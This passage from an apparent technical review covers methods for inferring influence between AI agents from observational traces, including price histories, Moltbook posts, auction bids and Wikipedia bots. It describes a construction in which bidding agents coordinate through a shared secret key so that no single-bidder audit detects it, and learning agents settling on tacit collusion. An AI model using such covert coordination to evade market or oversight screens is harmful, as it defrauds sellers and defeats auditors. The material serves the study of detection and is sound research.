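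These remedies are harder for an outsider to apply than for an experimenter. Choosing which rounds to drop requires knowing when the agents stopped exploring, and choosing a block length requires some idea of how fast their behaviour drifts. An outsider with a single price history may know neither, and Papadopoulos and Psannis describe this case as an open problem. The remedies also don't deal with hidden common causes. The prices in the common-cost case don't drift at all, so the test would still flag A as influencing B after any of these corrections.

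### Turning posts into variables

To apply the same formula to a content stream, an analyst must choose which feature of a post counts as the action. Ver Steeg and Galstyan used only timing in their 2011 study of Twitter. Their variable was whether a user posted a link in a given second, and they summarized each user's past with three yes-or-no entries: whether the user had posted in the last 10 minutes, in the 2 hours before that, and in the 24 hours before that. This gives only eight possible histories per user, which keeps the bias manageable.

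The links themselves, which the calculation ignored, provided a way to check the results. The transfer entropy between a user and a follower had a correlation of 0.22 with the number of links the follower posted after the user did. This correlation is weak, but the method used only the times of the posts.

The 20 highest transfer entropy values all belonged to pairs of promotional accounts. The top pair posted identical messages within seconds of each other, so one operator may well have run both accounts. The Brazilian presidential candidate Marina Silva and a news service had high transfer entropy in both directions, though neither ever reposted or mentioned the other. Ver Steeg and Galstyan attribute this to the election and its debates, which drove the activity of both.

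In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) measured influence between Twitter users from the content of their tweets. They represented each tweet by its weights on 125 topics, using a topic model, which learns topics from words that tend to occur together. They then tested whether one user's latest tweet helped predict the topics of a second user's next tweet, given the second user's previous tweet. Combinations of 125 continuous numbers can't be counted, so they used an estimator based on the distances between similar cases. It works with this many numbers because most people write about only a handful of topics.

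Among 770 users, one of the strongest links joined two accounts that never followed or mentioned each other. Transfer entropy was 0.24 nats in one direction and 0.01 in the other. The researchers read the 288 exchanges between the accounts and found that 228 concerned the same news story. They thought that if both accounts were simply posting from one news site, the order would sometimes have been reversed, which it never was. But they also noted that one account might have received the news sooner. The news site would then play the same role as the supplier in the common-cost case.

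They also tested the measure on 38 users who often addressed each other by name. A pair in which one user had mentioned the other scored higher than a pair without a mention 64.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is far too weak to identify who influenced whom in a single case.

Another option is to count posts on a subject, as Castro-Gonzalez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) did for 581 British members of parliament and 8,606 journalists in *Who is driving the conversation?*. In a preliminary Granger test, the journalists' activity helped predict the politicians' on Brexit and COVID-19 at every lag from one to seven days. The results for the cost of living and the war in Ukraine were not significant. Counts like these describe whole groups, so they can't show which journalist any politician had read.

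### Semantic transfer entropy

Topic weights discard most of what a post contains. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, June 2026) proposed semantic transfer entropy, which uses a language model as the forecaster and so takes in the full text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. To measure A's influence on a message from B, the method runs the model over the conversation twice. In one run, the model can use everything before B's message. The other run blocks attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, from B's message to A's recent messages. The score is the difference in the log-probability of B's message between the two runs, divided by its number of tokens. If B's tokens each have a probability of 1/4 with A's messages visible and 1/8 without them, the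 score is 1 bit per token.

The forecast still uses everyone else's messages, as in the conditional Granger test, so the score is meant to capture only A's direct contribution. But some of A's content may still reach the forecast through replies to A.

The first experiment used 3,000 artificial conversations in which each speaker was either "flexible" or "rigid". Flexible speakers had slightly more predictive influence on their partners than rigid ones, at 0.52 against 0.46 bits per token. GPT-5-nano wrote both sides of each conversation in a single call, so the experiment shows that the score responds to style but doesn't test whether it can detect influence between separate agents.

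The second experiment used 300 real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. The average score was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in reverse. The score did not predict whether the persuadee donated, so it measures influence on what people say, which may differ from influence on what they do. The paper's regression also appears to contradict these averages. It labels each message by the role of the person being influenced, and it gives persuadees a score 2.24 bits lower than persuaders, when the averages imply a higher one.

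In the third experiment, on 133 counselling sessions, therapist-to-client scores averaged 1.62 in sessions that experts considered poor and 0.76 in good ones. This fits the theory that good counsellors of this type follow the client's lead, though only 23 of the sessions were poor. The main differences had the same direction with all three language models tested, but their sizes varied, so scores from different models aren't comparable.

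Goodall and colleagues also tried to separate joint contributions from individual ones, which James and colleagues said transfer entropy fails to do. In student essays, two premises together supplied 0.32 bits per token about a claim beyond what each supplied separately, but premises from unrelated essays gave 0.51 bits. The researchers attribute this result to how their method divides the total, so a positive value alone is not a sign that two sources acted together.

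None of the three conversation experiments tested pairs who had never met, the control that exposed the problem with learning agents. Scoring a persuader from one conversation against a persuadee from another would show how much of the 1.70 bits comes from a shared subject and script. Goodall and colleagues say that a causal reading requires a stable process, an adequate language model and no hidden factor driving both speakers. Two agents that summarize the same press release violate the last condition. The earlier summary makes the later one easier to predict, even if the second agent never saw it.

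## Hidden common causes

The supplier in the common-cost case is outside both shops. AI agents can also have a common cause built into them, or have the same owner.

Shared news and costs are the most familiar hidden common causes. When a central bank changes its interest rate, many trading agents may react within minutes, in an order that depends on how often each one checks the news. Such events usually leave public records, so an analyst can look for them afterwards.

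A shared base model is harder to detect. Companies build many agents on the same few language models, and two agents on one model may respond alike to a new situation even though neither has any information about the other. Public traces rarely show which model an account uses. The shared model is also in use throughout the record, so analysts can't look for its effect on a particular date.

An operator can also run several agents under different names and change all their instructions at about the same time. The agents' behavior then changes together because of the operator, but in the trace they look like separate decision-makers influencing each other.

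### When similar agents choose to interact

Social scientists first encountered these problems when studying people. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes two sources of false contagion. Environmental confounding occurs when people with social ties share surroundings that affect them. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. For example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change both students' weight, so one student's weight seems to have influenced the other's.

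Shalizi and Thomas (2011), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that homophily and contagion can't in general be told apart by observation. Their argument rests on a causal graph, which looks like this for two agents:

- A's hidden trait → A's earlier action
- A's hidden trait → the tie between A and B ← B's hidden trait
- B's hidden trait → B's later action
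- A's earlier action → B's later action (only if there is contagion)

Even if A's and B's traits are independent in the whole population, they are correlated among pairs with a tie when ties form mostly between similar agents. A study of contagion looks only at these pairs. A's earlier action reflects A's trait, so it helps to predict B's later action even if there is no contagion. Statisticians call the tie a collider because both traits affect whether it forms, and selecting cases by a collider creates a correlation between its causes.

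Suppose half the agents on a platform run on one base model and half on another. Agents on the first model post about cryptocurrency on 80% of days, and agents on the second on 20%. Agents follow only accounts that run on their own model, and nothing they read affects what they post. If A posted about cryptocurrency yesterday, the probability that A's follower B does so today is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If A did not, the probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For two agents picked at random, the probability is 0.5 whether or not the first one posted about cryptocurrency yesterday.

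The Granger test and transfer entropy take B's past into account, but controlling for B's last post removes only part of this gap. Among followers who also posted about cryptocurrency yesterday, the probability is still 0.76 if A did and 0.50 if A did not. A long history of B's posts would reveal B's model and close the gap, but only because the trait in this example never changes and always acts in the same way. If a trait first affects B's posts today, B's earlier posts contain no evidence of it.

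Shalizi and Thomas showed with simulations that hidden traits can produce an asymmetry in how strongly two people's behaviour is linked, even without contagion. Some researchers had hoped to use such asymmetries to detect influence, because if B follows A but A doesn't follow B, influence should run only from A to B, whereas similarity is mutual. Shalizi and Thomas also showed that simple imitation between neighbours can create a strong correlation between a lasting trait and a behaviour that the trait doesn't affect. So if agents on one base model all favour a topic, the model may not be the reason. *Beyond Contagion* concludes from these results that the problems can be solved only with assumptions about the causal structure that come from outside the data.

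### Contagion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for language-model agents, opened in late January 2026 and gave researchers a large stream of content to search for contagion. The agents post and comment in topical communities, while people are only supposed to watch.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 agents during the first month. A language model labelled each post and comment for conflict, meaning open hostility towards another agent. The share of hostile comments was 3.6% under peaceful posts and 13.7% under hostile ones. After a hostile first comment, it rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. The paper describes conflict as contagious but reports no adjustment for common causes, such as a subject that annoys everyone. A post complaining about spam may share its hostile tone with the comments below it only because of the subject.

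The finding on rewards is open to a similar objection. For 71.0% of 9,214 agents, posts matched the agent's stated persona less closely after its most upvoted post than before, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But agents were drifting from their personas anyway. Among those active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Automated token trading also surged suddenly, making up 96.0% of all posts on 9 February. An agent that joined in would have departed from its persona with or without upvotes.

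*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used nearly 1.5 million comments from the period up to 6 May. When a post or comment was negative, 29.67% of the replies to it were negative too. The share fell to 19.67% when the researchers shuffled which reply belonged to which parent. Replies therefore depend on what they answer, but shuffling breaks the link between parent and reply in subject as well as tone, so it can't show whether subject or tone matters.

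Ben Chaabane and colleagues also expected that, if sentiment spread over time, one day's posts would predict the next day's comments better than they predicted the same day's. The two correlations were almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. A slow change in what agents discuss would produce this pattern without any contagion. The researchers conclude that replies mostly neutralize negativity, and state that reply links show association, not causal intent.

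*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) has the design that does the most to rule out common causes. Whenever an agent commented on a post, Li, Li and Zhou measured how similar the agent's own posts were to it before and after the comment, using, for example, 20 posts on each side. Any fixed resemblance, such as one due to a shared base model or prompt, is present in both windows and cancels out. To account for the day's news, they repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The average change was about zero in both cases. They suggest that what an agent writes depends on its underlying model or initial prompt rather than on its contacts.

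This is decent evidence against lasting influence on posts. But a brief effect would be diluted in an average over 20 posts, and the measure leaves out comments, which are most of what agents write. The random posts are also an imperfect control. Public data don't show what an agent read without commenting, so some of those posts may have influenced it too.

| Study | Main result | Same news | Same base model | Same operator |
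|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | More conflict after conflict | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Ben chaabane and colleagues | More negative replies to negative parents, but no stronger link on the next day | Not separated from influence | Not addressed | Not addressed, though removing the most active tenth of agents lowers 29.67% to 23.46% |
| Li and colleagues | No convergence after commenting | Random posts from the same day | Cancels if its effect is constant | Cancels only if instructions stay the same |

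Accounts on Moltbook can behave alike because they share an operator. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. One operator may well have run them all, but Price and colleagues make no claim about this, because the platform verified accounts poorly and public traces can't separate human prompting from agents' own initiative. The MoltNet data include information about the owner's X account for 35.3% of agents, so a reanalysis could at least exclude pairs known to have the same owner.

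### Why one bidder's record is not enough

Agents can have a common cause even when each one looks independent on its own. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show this for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They split each bid into a part that public information explains and a remainder. Remainders are independent across competing bidders, but a common cause may make them rise and fall together without changing the distribution of any one bidder's remainders.

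Their construction needs no messages. The members of a group share a secret key, and each member combines it with public data about the auction to compute the same random-looking number z. Each member also draws a private number e and uses

√ρ·z + √(1−ρ)·e

If z and e are independent standard normal numbers, the result has variance ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, so it is also standard normal for every ρ from 0 to 1. A final step converts it to the distribution the bidder would have had under competition. The remainders are independent at ρ = 0, and members with the same distribution have identical remainders at ρ = 1.

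One bidder's history therefore has exactly the same distribution whether or not the bidders coordinate, so a test that uses only that history must flag both cases equally often. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it will detect coordination 5% of the time, however long the record. In simulations with 20,000 auctions and perfect coordination, a combination of six such tests flagged 2.0% of cases, while a test that compared two bidders flagged them all.

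The seller loses money even though no individual bidder's prices look abnormal. If two bids are each uniform between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent but only 1/2 when they are identical. The group doesn't always gain what the seller loses, because lower bids also win less often. In the simulations, the group gained whenever all bidders had some unexplained variation but lost against a rival that always bid the same amount.

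The shared number has to be new in each auction. If it persists, each bidder's remainders become correlated over time, and a test of one bidder can detect the correlation. With a persistence of 0.5, the correlation between consecutive remainders was 0.40. With new numbers, the Granger test would also fail to detect the dependence, because one bidder's past remainders don't help predict another's next one. Only a comparison of bids within the same auction can detect it, and that comparison can't distinguish an agreement from a common cause.

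### A common base model

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a shared base model produces such dependence on its own. They deployed 20 language models from 19 developers with three prompts each, making 60 agents. The agents bid on synthetic orders for 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers removed the variation in bids that the orders' features could explain and correlated what remained.

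The remaining correlation depended on how thoroughly the analysis adjusted for the six features. At a temperature of 0.3, adjusting for two of them left a correlation of +0.110 between deployments of the same model and +0.023 between different models. The strictest adjustment used all six features with their squares and interactions, and made its predictions on held-out data. It left a correlation of +0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) between deployments of the same model and +0.0001 between different models.

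A common base model can produce correlations between agents that have different instructions and no contact, but the effect is small and varied between developers from −0.05 to +0.17. The correlation fell as temperature rose (p = 0.002), which fits the idea that randomness breaks the link. Under the strictest adjustment, the interval excluded zero only at temperature 0.3. An auditor would need about 2,800 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053 in a single pair, even if all unrelated pairs were exactly independent.

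Models from different developers can be much more alike on other tasks. Xu and colleagues cite a forecasting study in which the errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that forecasts converge because forecasting has a right answer and bidding does not. An analyst therefore can't assume that agents on different models are independent, or that the correlation between models on one task will be the same on another.

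### How dependent ordinary bidders are

In real markets, unrelated pairs of agents are far from independent. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of MEV-Boost, an auction in which firms called builders bid to add the next block of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain. Their data covered 77,684 bids from 39 builders. To flag no more than 5% of ordinary pairs, a screen must set its threshold at the 95th percentile of those pairs' correlations. That threshold was +0.81 after the researchers removed pairs with a known common operator. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same times, which they assumed share infrastructure.

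A longer record barely lowers the threshold. For 55 pairs with at least 3,000 auctions in common, using 30 times as many auctions reduced the correlation expected by chance from 0.153 to 0.028, but reduced the observed threshold only from 0.910 to 0.893. The dependence is real, so more data only makes the estimate more precise. Removing five common statistical factors didn't lower the threshold much either.

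Such a screen would not detect a link as weak as the one between language models, at +0.053. But builders don't run language models, and Xu and colleagues argue that the two results are connected without measuring the connection. They also can't verify that the pairs they treat as ordinary are honest. If some were colluding, the true threshold would be lower.

The strongest correlations, up to +0.992, were between five pairs of identities. Each pair belonged to a single operator, and an operator may lawfully run more than one identity. Xu and colleagues therefore propose using correlation to count independent decision-makers instead of to look for conspiracies. In distinguishing known same-operator pairs from others, correlation scored 0.951 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the known pairs came from only six operators, so the uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.754 to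 0.993. On one day's data, grouping 40 identities into 23 operators raised the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration, from 0.066 to 0.228.

### Wikipedia's bots

Two studies of Wikipedia illustrate the same difficulty with state histories. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2017) examined reverts, edits that undo another editor's change, in 13 language editions over ten years. On the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted each other an average of 3 times. Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted many of the bot exchanges as conflict.

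Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker (2017) reanalysed such reverts in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They read the edits in context and sorted them by the explanations that bots leave with each change. Most were routine maintenance. One common kind involves redirects, pages that send readers to another title. When an editor renames an article, a bot updates the redirects that point to it. If someone later restores the old name, another bot changes the redirects back. The page history then shows one bot undoing another's work, but both bots followed the same rule, and a human decision recorded on a different page caused each edit.

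The first bot did affect the second in this example, because the second would have had nothing to change back without the first bot's edit. The history therefore contained a real interventional link, but that link was not evidence of a fight. A record of why each bot made its edits resolved the question, and price series have no equivalent record.

### What each remedy assumes

Adjusting for a recorded common cause works only if the record is accurate. In the common-cost case, suppose the analyst's figures for the supplier's cost contain random errors whose variance is a quarter of the cost's. Adjusting for these figures lowers Geweke's measure from 0.446 to 0.107 instead of to zero, and with a long enough record the analyst will still infer the false link. A's price must also sometimes change for reasons other than the cost. If it always equals the cost, it adds nothing to a forecast that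 already includes the cost, even if B is watching A and not the supplier.

Partial Granger causality tries to remove a common cause that nobody recorded. It uses a third series, C, as a stand-in. If a hidden shock hits B and C in the same hour, C's forecast error reveals part of it. The method therefore replaces the variance of B's forecast errors with

variance of B's errors − (covariance of B's and C's errors)² ÷ variance of C's errors

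The method computes this quantity with and without A's past and takes the logarithm of the ratio, as Geweke's measure does. Arai objects that this removes what B shares with C, whereas the false link comes from what B shares with A. The method also accounts only for simultaneous shocks, not the delayed ones that cause false links. Some implementations have also returned negative values, which critics regard as a serious flaw.

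Arai's own version adds A's last surprise to the forecast of B. The surprise is the part of A's price that A's own past didn't predict. A common shock should reach B only through this surprise, while a follower responds to A's whole price. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the method avoided the false links that the ordinary test found. With 75 observations, it still produced some false links. It was always less likely than the ordinary test to detect real links. The method assumes that B doesn't influence A and that the hidden shocks are independent over time. It also needs A's price to be partly predictable. In the two-shop example, A's price is a fresh draw each hour, so the price and the surprise are identical and the method can't separate them.

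*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) infers the common cause from the behaviour of all agents together. The agents are simulated vehicles merging onto a motorway, and they may slow down because of each other or because of congestion ahead. A neural network takes the last ten steps of every vehicle's observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over possible shared contexts. Another network predicts how one vehicle will respond to another's actual action, and how it would respond on average to all the actions the other might have taken. The difference between these two predictions is the estimated influence. The method repeats this for 64 sampled contexts and keeps only the influences that remain strong across them.

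Treating an inferred link as causal assumes that nothing else influences both vehicles once the inferred context and the responding vehicle's own observation are known. Teng and colleagues tested the method on three vehicles, A, B and C. B sometimes copied A, C sometimes copied B, and all three followed a hidden preference 60% of the time. When B and C copied 20% of the time, the method found both real links and selected each false one at most 1% of the time. When they copied 10% of the time, it still found the real links 95% and 91% of the time, but it also reported a false link from A to C 68% of the time and from C to B 57%.

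These conditions were favourable because the preference stayed fixed throughout each run, and the method had 1,000 training runs and access to what every vehicle observed. Someone with only the public prices of competing shops would have much less information. The method compares each link with the average strength of all links, which probably makes false links easier to accept as the real ones weaken.

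A negative control tests for a common cause without removing it. The control is an outcome that the suspected cause would affect but A could not. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* describes how Cohen-Cole and Fletcher used acne and headaches as controls, since friends are unlikely to catch them from each other. Standard methods still found apparent influence between adolescents, but it shrank towards zero and lost statistical significance once the analysis allowed for differences between schools.

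For the two shops, a control might be the price of a toaster that B buys from the same supplier and A doesn't sell. If A's kettle price predicts B's toaster price an hour later, the supplier is a likely reason. This assumes that A's kettle price has no effect on B's toaster price, and that the supplier's costs for the two products move together. If a cost shock affects only kettles, it won't show up in the toaster price, and the false link will remain.

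### Adjustment compared with an experiment

In *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects* (2017), Dean Eckles and Eytan Bakshy measured how much bias adjustment removes in practice when estimating influence between people. They asked how much more likely Facebook users are to share a link after seeing that a friend has shared it. They took the correct answer from a randomised experiment with 220 million observations. They then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million observations of users who, for ordinary reasons, had not seen the friend's link, and tried to recover the same answer by adjustment.

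Without adjustment, the observational estimate overstated the effect by 320%. Adjusting for common variables such as age and sex made little difference. Adjusting for a measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and using a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%. The resulting estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

This suggests that an analyst with detailed records of what agents did before may still be able to infer influence between them, even if they are similar. Eckles and Bakshy had such records from the platform itself, including which users had seen which links. They also caution that the method may work less well for rare or new behaviours, because people's past behaviour then offers little to adjust for. A similar problem arises when an operator switches agents to a new base model, since their earlier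 behaviour may poorly predict how they will respond.

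## Feedback and coarse timestamps

In the earlier feedback example, where each shop responds to the other, regressions on hourly prices recover both reactions because each appears an hour after its cause. When the record is too coarse to show that order, feedback becomes much harder to untangle than one-way influence. An analyst may then be unable to tell which shop influences which, even after recording every common cause.

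### Two reactions within one interval

Suppose the shops react to each other within minutes, but the record holds only one price per shop per day. Let a and b be the deviations of those prices from their usual levels:

a = β·b + u

b = γ·a + v

Here β is A's reaction to B, γ is B's reaction to A, and u and v are independent shocks. The record supplies three numbers: the variances of the two prices and the correlation between them. The equations have four unknowns: β, γ and the variances of u and v. If both prices have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, every pair of reactions that satisfies

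β = (0.6 − γ) / (1 − 0.6·γ)

fits the record perfectly. B may follow A (γ = 0.6, β = 0), A may follow B (γ = 0, β = 0.6), or each may follow the other (γ = β = 1/3). If someone raised A's price by 1 from outside, B's price would rise by 0.6 in the first case, by nothing in the second and by 0.33 in the third. An analyst who knew that influence ran only from A to B could set β to zero and read γ off the correlation. With mutual reaction, one correlation has to account for two effects, however long the record. Economists call this problem simultaneity, and they first studied it in markets where price and quantity determine each other.

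To separate the two effects, the analyst needs a factor that changes one price and has no direct effect on the other. Econometricians call such a factor an instrumental variable. Suppose A's courier changes its delivery fee, A adds the change to its price, and B uses a different courier. When both reactions are 1/3, a $1 fee rise raises A's price by $1.125 and B's by $0.375 once the shops have finished responding to each other. Dividing B's increase by A's gives 0.375/1.125 = 1/3, which is B's reaction to A. This works even if a hidden common cause drives u and v, provided the fee is unrelated to that cause. To estimate A's reaction to B, the analyst needs a second factor that directly changes only B's price.

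### Following an average

Many agents respond to a whole group rather than one rival. A repricing agent might aim for the average price in its category, which includes its own price. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the resulting difficulty the reflection problem.

Suppose every agent in a large category sets its price p from the category's average price m and its own cost c:

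p = β·m + k·c + noise

The average consists of the same prices that the equation is meant to explain. Averaging both sides gives m = k·c̄/(1 − β), where c̄ is the average cost. Putting this back into the first equation gives

p = k·c + [β/(1 − β)]·k·c̄ + noise

If all sellers in the category have the same cost, the equation reduces to p = k·c/(1 − β) + noise, and only the ratio k/(1 − β) can be estimated. Agents that ignore the average and pass on their whole cost (β = 0, k = 1) produce the same prices as agents that match half of the average and pass on half of their cost (β = 0.5, k = 0.5). If one seller's cost rose by $1 and nobody else's did, that seller's price would rise by $1 in the first case and by about 50 cents in the second.

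Costs must therefore differ between sellers in the same category. Average costs must also differ between categories, because otherwise the term in c̄ is a constant that the analyst can't tell apart from a fixed markup. In Manski's words, cost and category must be "moderately related". The method also assumes that agents don't react directly to their rivals' costs, which they might do if they all read the same supplier's price list. Such a reaction would also appear in the coefficient on c̄.

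The problem is worse if the analyst doesn't know which group each agent follows. In the working-paper version, Manski (1991) proves that data on behaviour can't reveal the groups. However the sellers are grouped, regressing their prices on their group's average price gives a coefficient of exactly 1, because that average is calculated from the same prices. An analyst who grouped sellers by the first letter of their names would therefore see apparently perfect conformity within each group.

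*Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) describes a later solution, by Bramoullé and colleagues, for agents that follow different rivals. If A watches C and C watches D, but A doesn't watch D, then D's cost can affect A's price only through C's price, so it can be used in the same way as the courier fee. *Social Interactions in Endogenous Groups* (2023) notes that this fails when everyone follows one average that includes themselves, because then no rival is two steps away. The method also requires a list of who watches whom, which is close to the missing read record.

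### A state that one agent holds steady

Feedback can also hide an effect completely. Suppose two agents manage the stock in a shared warehouse. Let s be the stock's deviation from its target, and let a and b be the units that A and B add in an hour, with negative numbers for removals:

s = a + b + noise

B sees A's orders and cancels them by setting b = −a. The stock then equals its target plus noise and is uncorrelated with A's action, although each unit A adds would raise the stock by one if B did nothing. If someone forced A to add a unit and left B free to respond, B would remove a unit and the stock would not change. A therefore has strong interventional influence on B but none on the stock, and the stock's history alone shows neither A's direct effect nor B's response.

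Recording both agents' actions doesn't solve the problem. If each unit from A changes the stock by θ and each unit from B by φ, then b = −a implies s = (θ − φ)·a + noise. We can infer from the data that θ and φ are equal, but not whether both are 1 or both are 0, as they would be if neither agent's orders were ever delivered.

Control engineers have long studied this problem as closed-loop identification, which means estimating how a system responds while a controller is acting on it. They often have to work this way because some systems are unstable without the controller, and safety or cost may rule out switching it off (*Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, 2024). An analyst usually can't switch off a company's agent either.

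Their remedy is outside excitation, which is variation in the controller's action that doesn't come from the system itself. If B sets b = −a + r, where r is an independent random adjustment, the two actions no longer cancel exactly, and a regression of s on a and b recovers both effects. This takes longer when the adjustment is smaller. Suppose A's action and the noise each have variance 1. To estimate A's effect with a standard error of 0.1, the analyst needs about 500 hours if r has a standard deviation of 0.5, but about 10,000 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

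Often B can't see A's orders and responds only to the stock. Let n stand for A's unrecorded orders and all other disturbances, and suppose that B corrects the stock within the recorded hour:

s = b + n

b = −s + r

Each unit from B still raises the stock by 1. But B's action now depends on n, so regressing s on b gives, on average,

(variance of r − variance of n) / (variance of r + variance of n)

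Without outside variation, the regression returns −1, which describes B's rule rather than the warehouse. If r and n have equal variances, it returns 0, and B appears to have no effect. If r has nine times the variance of n, it returns 0.8. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) likewise states that, for electrical loads, the bias is small when outside disturbances are large compared with the noise the loop feeds back.

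More data doesn't remove the bias. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods that ignore the feedback fail to recover the true system even with infinite data if their model of the noise is wrong. If the analyst has recorded r, the courier-fee calculation applies again, and dividing r's covariance with s by its covariance with b gives the correct answer of 1. This works however small r is, but a smaller r requires a longer record.

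Outside excitation restores the estimate if it changes the agent's action, is unrelated to the other disturbances and affects the state only through that action. It must also vary in enough different ways, which engineers call persistent excitation. If an order takes effect over several hours and the record is noisy, a single permanent increase shows the eventual total much better than the amount that arrives each hour. An adjustment that changes at random every hour can show both.

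### What slow recording does to a link

Coarse records create apparent simultaneity where none exists. In the follower case, A's hourly prices are independent draws, and influence runs only from A to B.

Suppose a collector stores both prices every two hours, starting at noon. B's price at two o'clock depends on A's price at one o'clock, which isn't in the record. The stored prices are all independent of each other, so no statistic computed from them can recover the link.

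Suppose instead that the collector stores two-hour averages, one of which covers noon and one o'clock. B's noon price responds to A's eleven o'clock price, which is in the previous average, while B's one o'clock price responds to A's noon price, which is in the same average. Half of B's reactions therefore appear simultaneous with their causes. With daily averages, 23 of every 24 reactions fall on the same day as their cause.

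| What the collector stores | Correlation of B's value with A's in the same row | Correlation of B's value with A's in the row before | Geweke's measure from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly prices | 0 | 0.6 | 0.446 |
| Every second hourly price | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-hour averages | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 |
| Daily averages | 0.575 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

With daily averages, the Granger test would need about 23 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the link. The same-day correlation of 0.575 would be obvious within weeks, but it has no direction, so the analyst again has only one correlation from which to estimate two unknown effects.

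Real prices usually persist for a while, so infrequent sampling tends to weaken the measured link more gradually than in this example. In *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, Barnett and Seth (2016) calculated how it weakens when one signal, such as a brain recording, drives another after a fixed delay. In their main example, the delay is 30 milliseconds and the effect of a disturbance on each signal fades over 5 or 6 milliseconds. When the sampling interval exceeds the delay, the Granger measure declines exponentially with the interval, and the chance of detecting the link soon drops sharply.

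They also found a "black spot" at sampling intervals between half the delay and the full delay, where detection becomes difficult and sometimes impossible. At these intervals, the first signal acts at a moment between two samples, too far from either to show up in them. If the same proportions held for repricing agents, a follower with a one-hour delay would be hard to detect from samples taken every 40 minutes. The problem is milder when signals change slowly relative to the delay, which is probably true of Amazon prices that stay the same for hours.

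For a recording of fixed length, the chance of detecting influence also falls towards zero as the sampling interval shrinks. Each forecast then covers so short a time that the other signal adds almost nothing, and the regression needs many more lags to reach back to the cause. The best interval in the example was well below the delay, so Barnett and Seth recommend trying a range of sampling rates. Their calculations cover one-way influence with a single delay, and they expect mutual influence with several delays to be far more complex.

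Barnett and Seth also discuss a "strong" version of the measure, which adds the simultaneous part of the link to the lagged part. For the two-hour averages, adding the simultaneous part doubles the measure from 0.105 to 0.211. But that part would be the same if B led A, so Barnett and Seth reject the sum as a measure of direction.

### Records with regular gaps

Two records with gaps can still be enough to infer influence if the gaps differ. Reiter (2026), in *P-Stationary Structural Equation Modeling*, examines which effects an analyst can recover when each series is missing values at regular times. The analyst first needs the dependence between the two series at every delay, and can estimate it at a given delay only if some recorded time in one series is that far from a recorded time in the other.

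If gaps repeat every two hours, the analyst needs at least one complete series to check every delay. With all of A's prices and every second price of B's, the analyst can compare B's price at two o'clock with A's at one, and the follower link reappears at its full strength of 0.6. If the analyst has A's prices only at odd hours and B's only at even hours, a one-hour delay happens to be visible, but a two-hour delay is not.

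For gaps that repeat every 24 hours, Reiter's general result guarantees that every delay is visible if the numbers of recorded hours in the two daily schedules add up to more than 24. Thirteen hours for A and twelve for B are always enough, as is a complete record of one shop with a single daily observation of the other. Twelve and twelve may not be enough, since both schedules could consist of the even hours. Some smaller schedules also work, but none do if the product of the two numbers is less than 24.

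When both shops' records have too many gaps, a third series can help. Suppose the collector has both prices only every second hour but knows A's delivery fee for every hour. The analyst can recover how the fee relates to each shop's price, and the ratio of the two relationships gives A's effect on B. Reiter proves that this works for almost all linear systems that meet the conditions, and gives an example in which no series is complete. The analyst has to know in advance which series can affect which, and how often the system's own behaviour repeats. The first requirement is demanding here, because whether A can affect B is often the question. The proof also assumes a perfectly measured distribution, so it doesn't indicate how many months of prices an analyst would need.

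### Threats that leave no trace

Even a complete record shows no response if nothing ever provokes one. Suppose two shops each charge $40 whatever happens. Two other shops, A and B, each charge $40 if the other did so in the previous hour, and $30 otherwise. Both pairs produce the same record, $40 every hour. A price cut by A would change B's next price, so A has interventional influence on B. But A never cuts its price, so no analysis of the record can distinguish the two pairs.

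Learning agents can arrive at such a pattern without being instructed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) simulated pairs of Q-learning agents that sold the same product. Demand was randomly high or low in each period, and the agents could see the current demand and each other's past prices. When the agents valued future profits nearly as much as present ones, most pairs settled on a constant price above the competitive level, regardless of demand.

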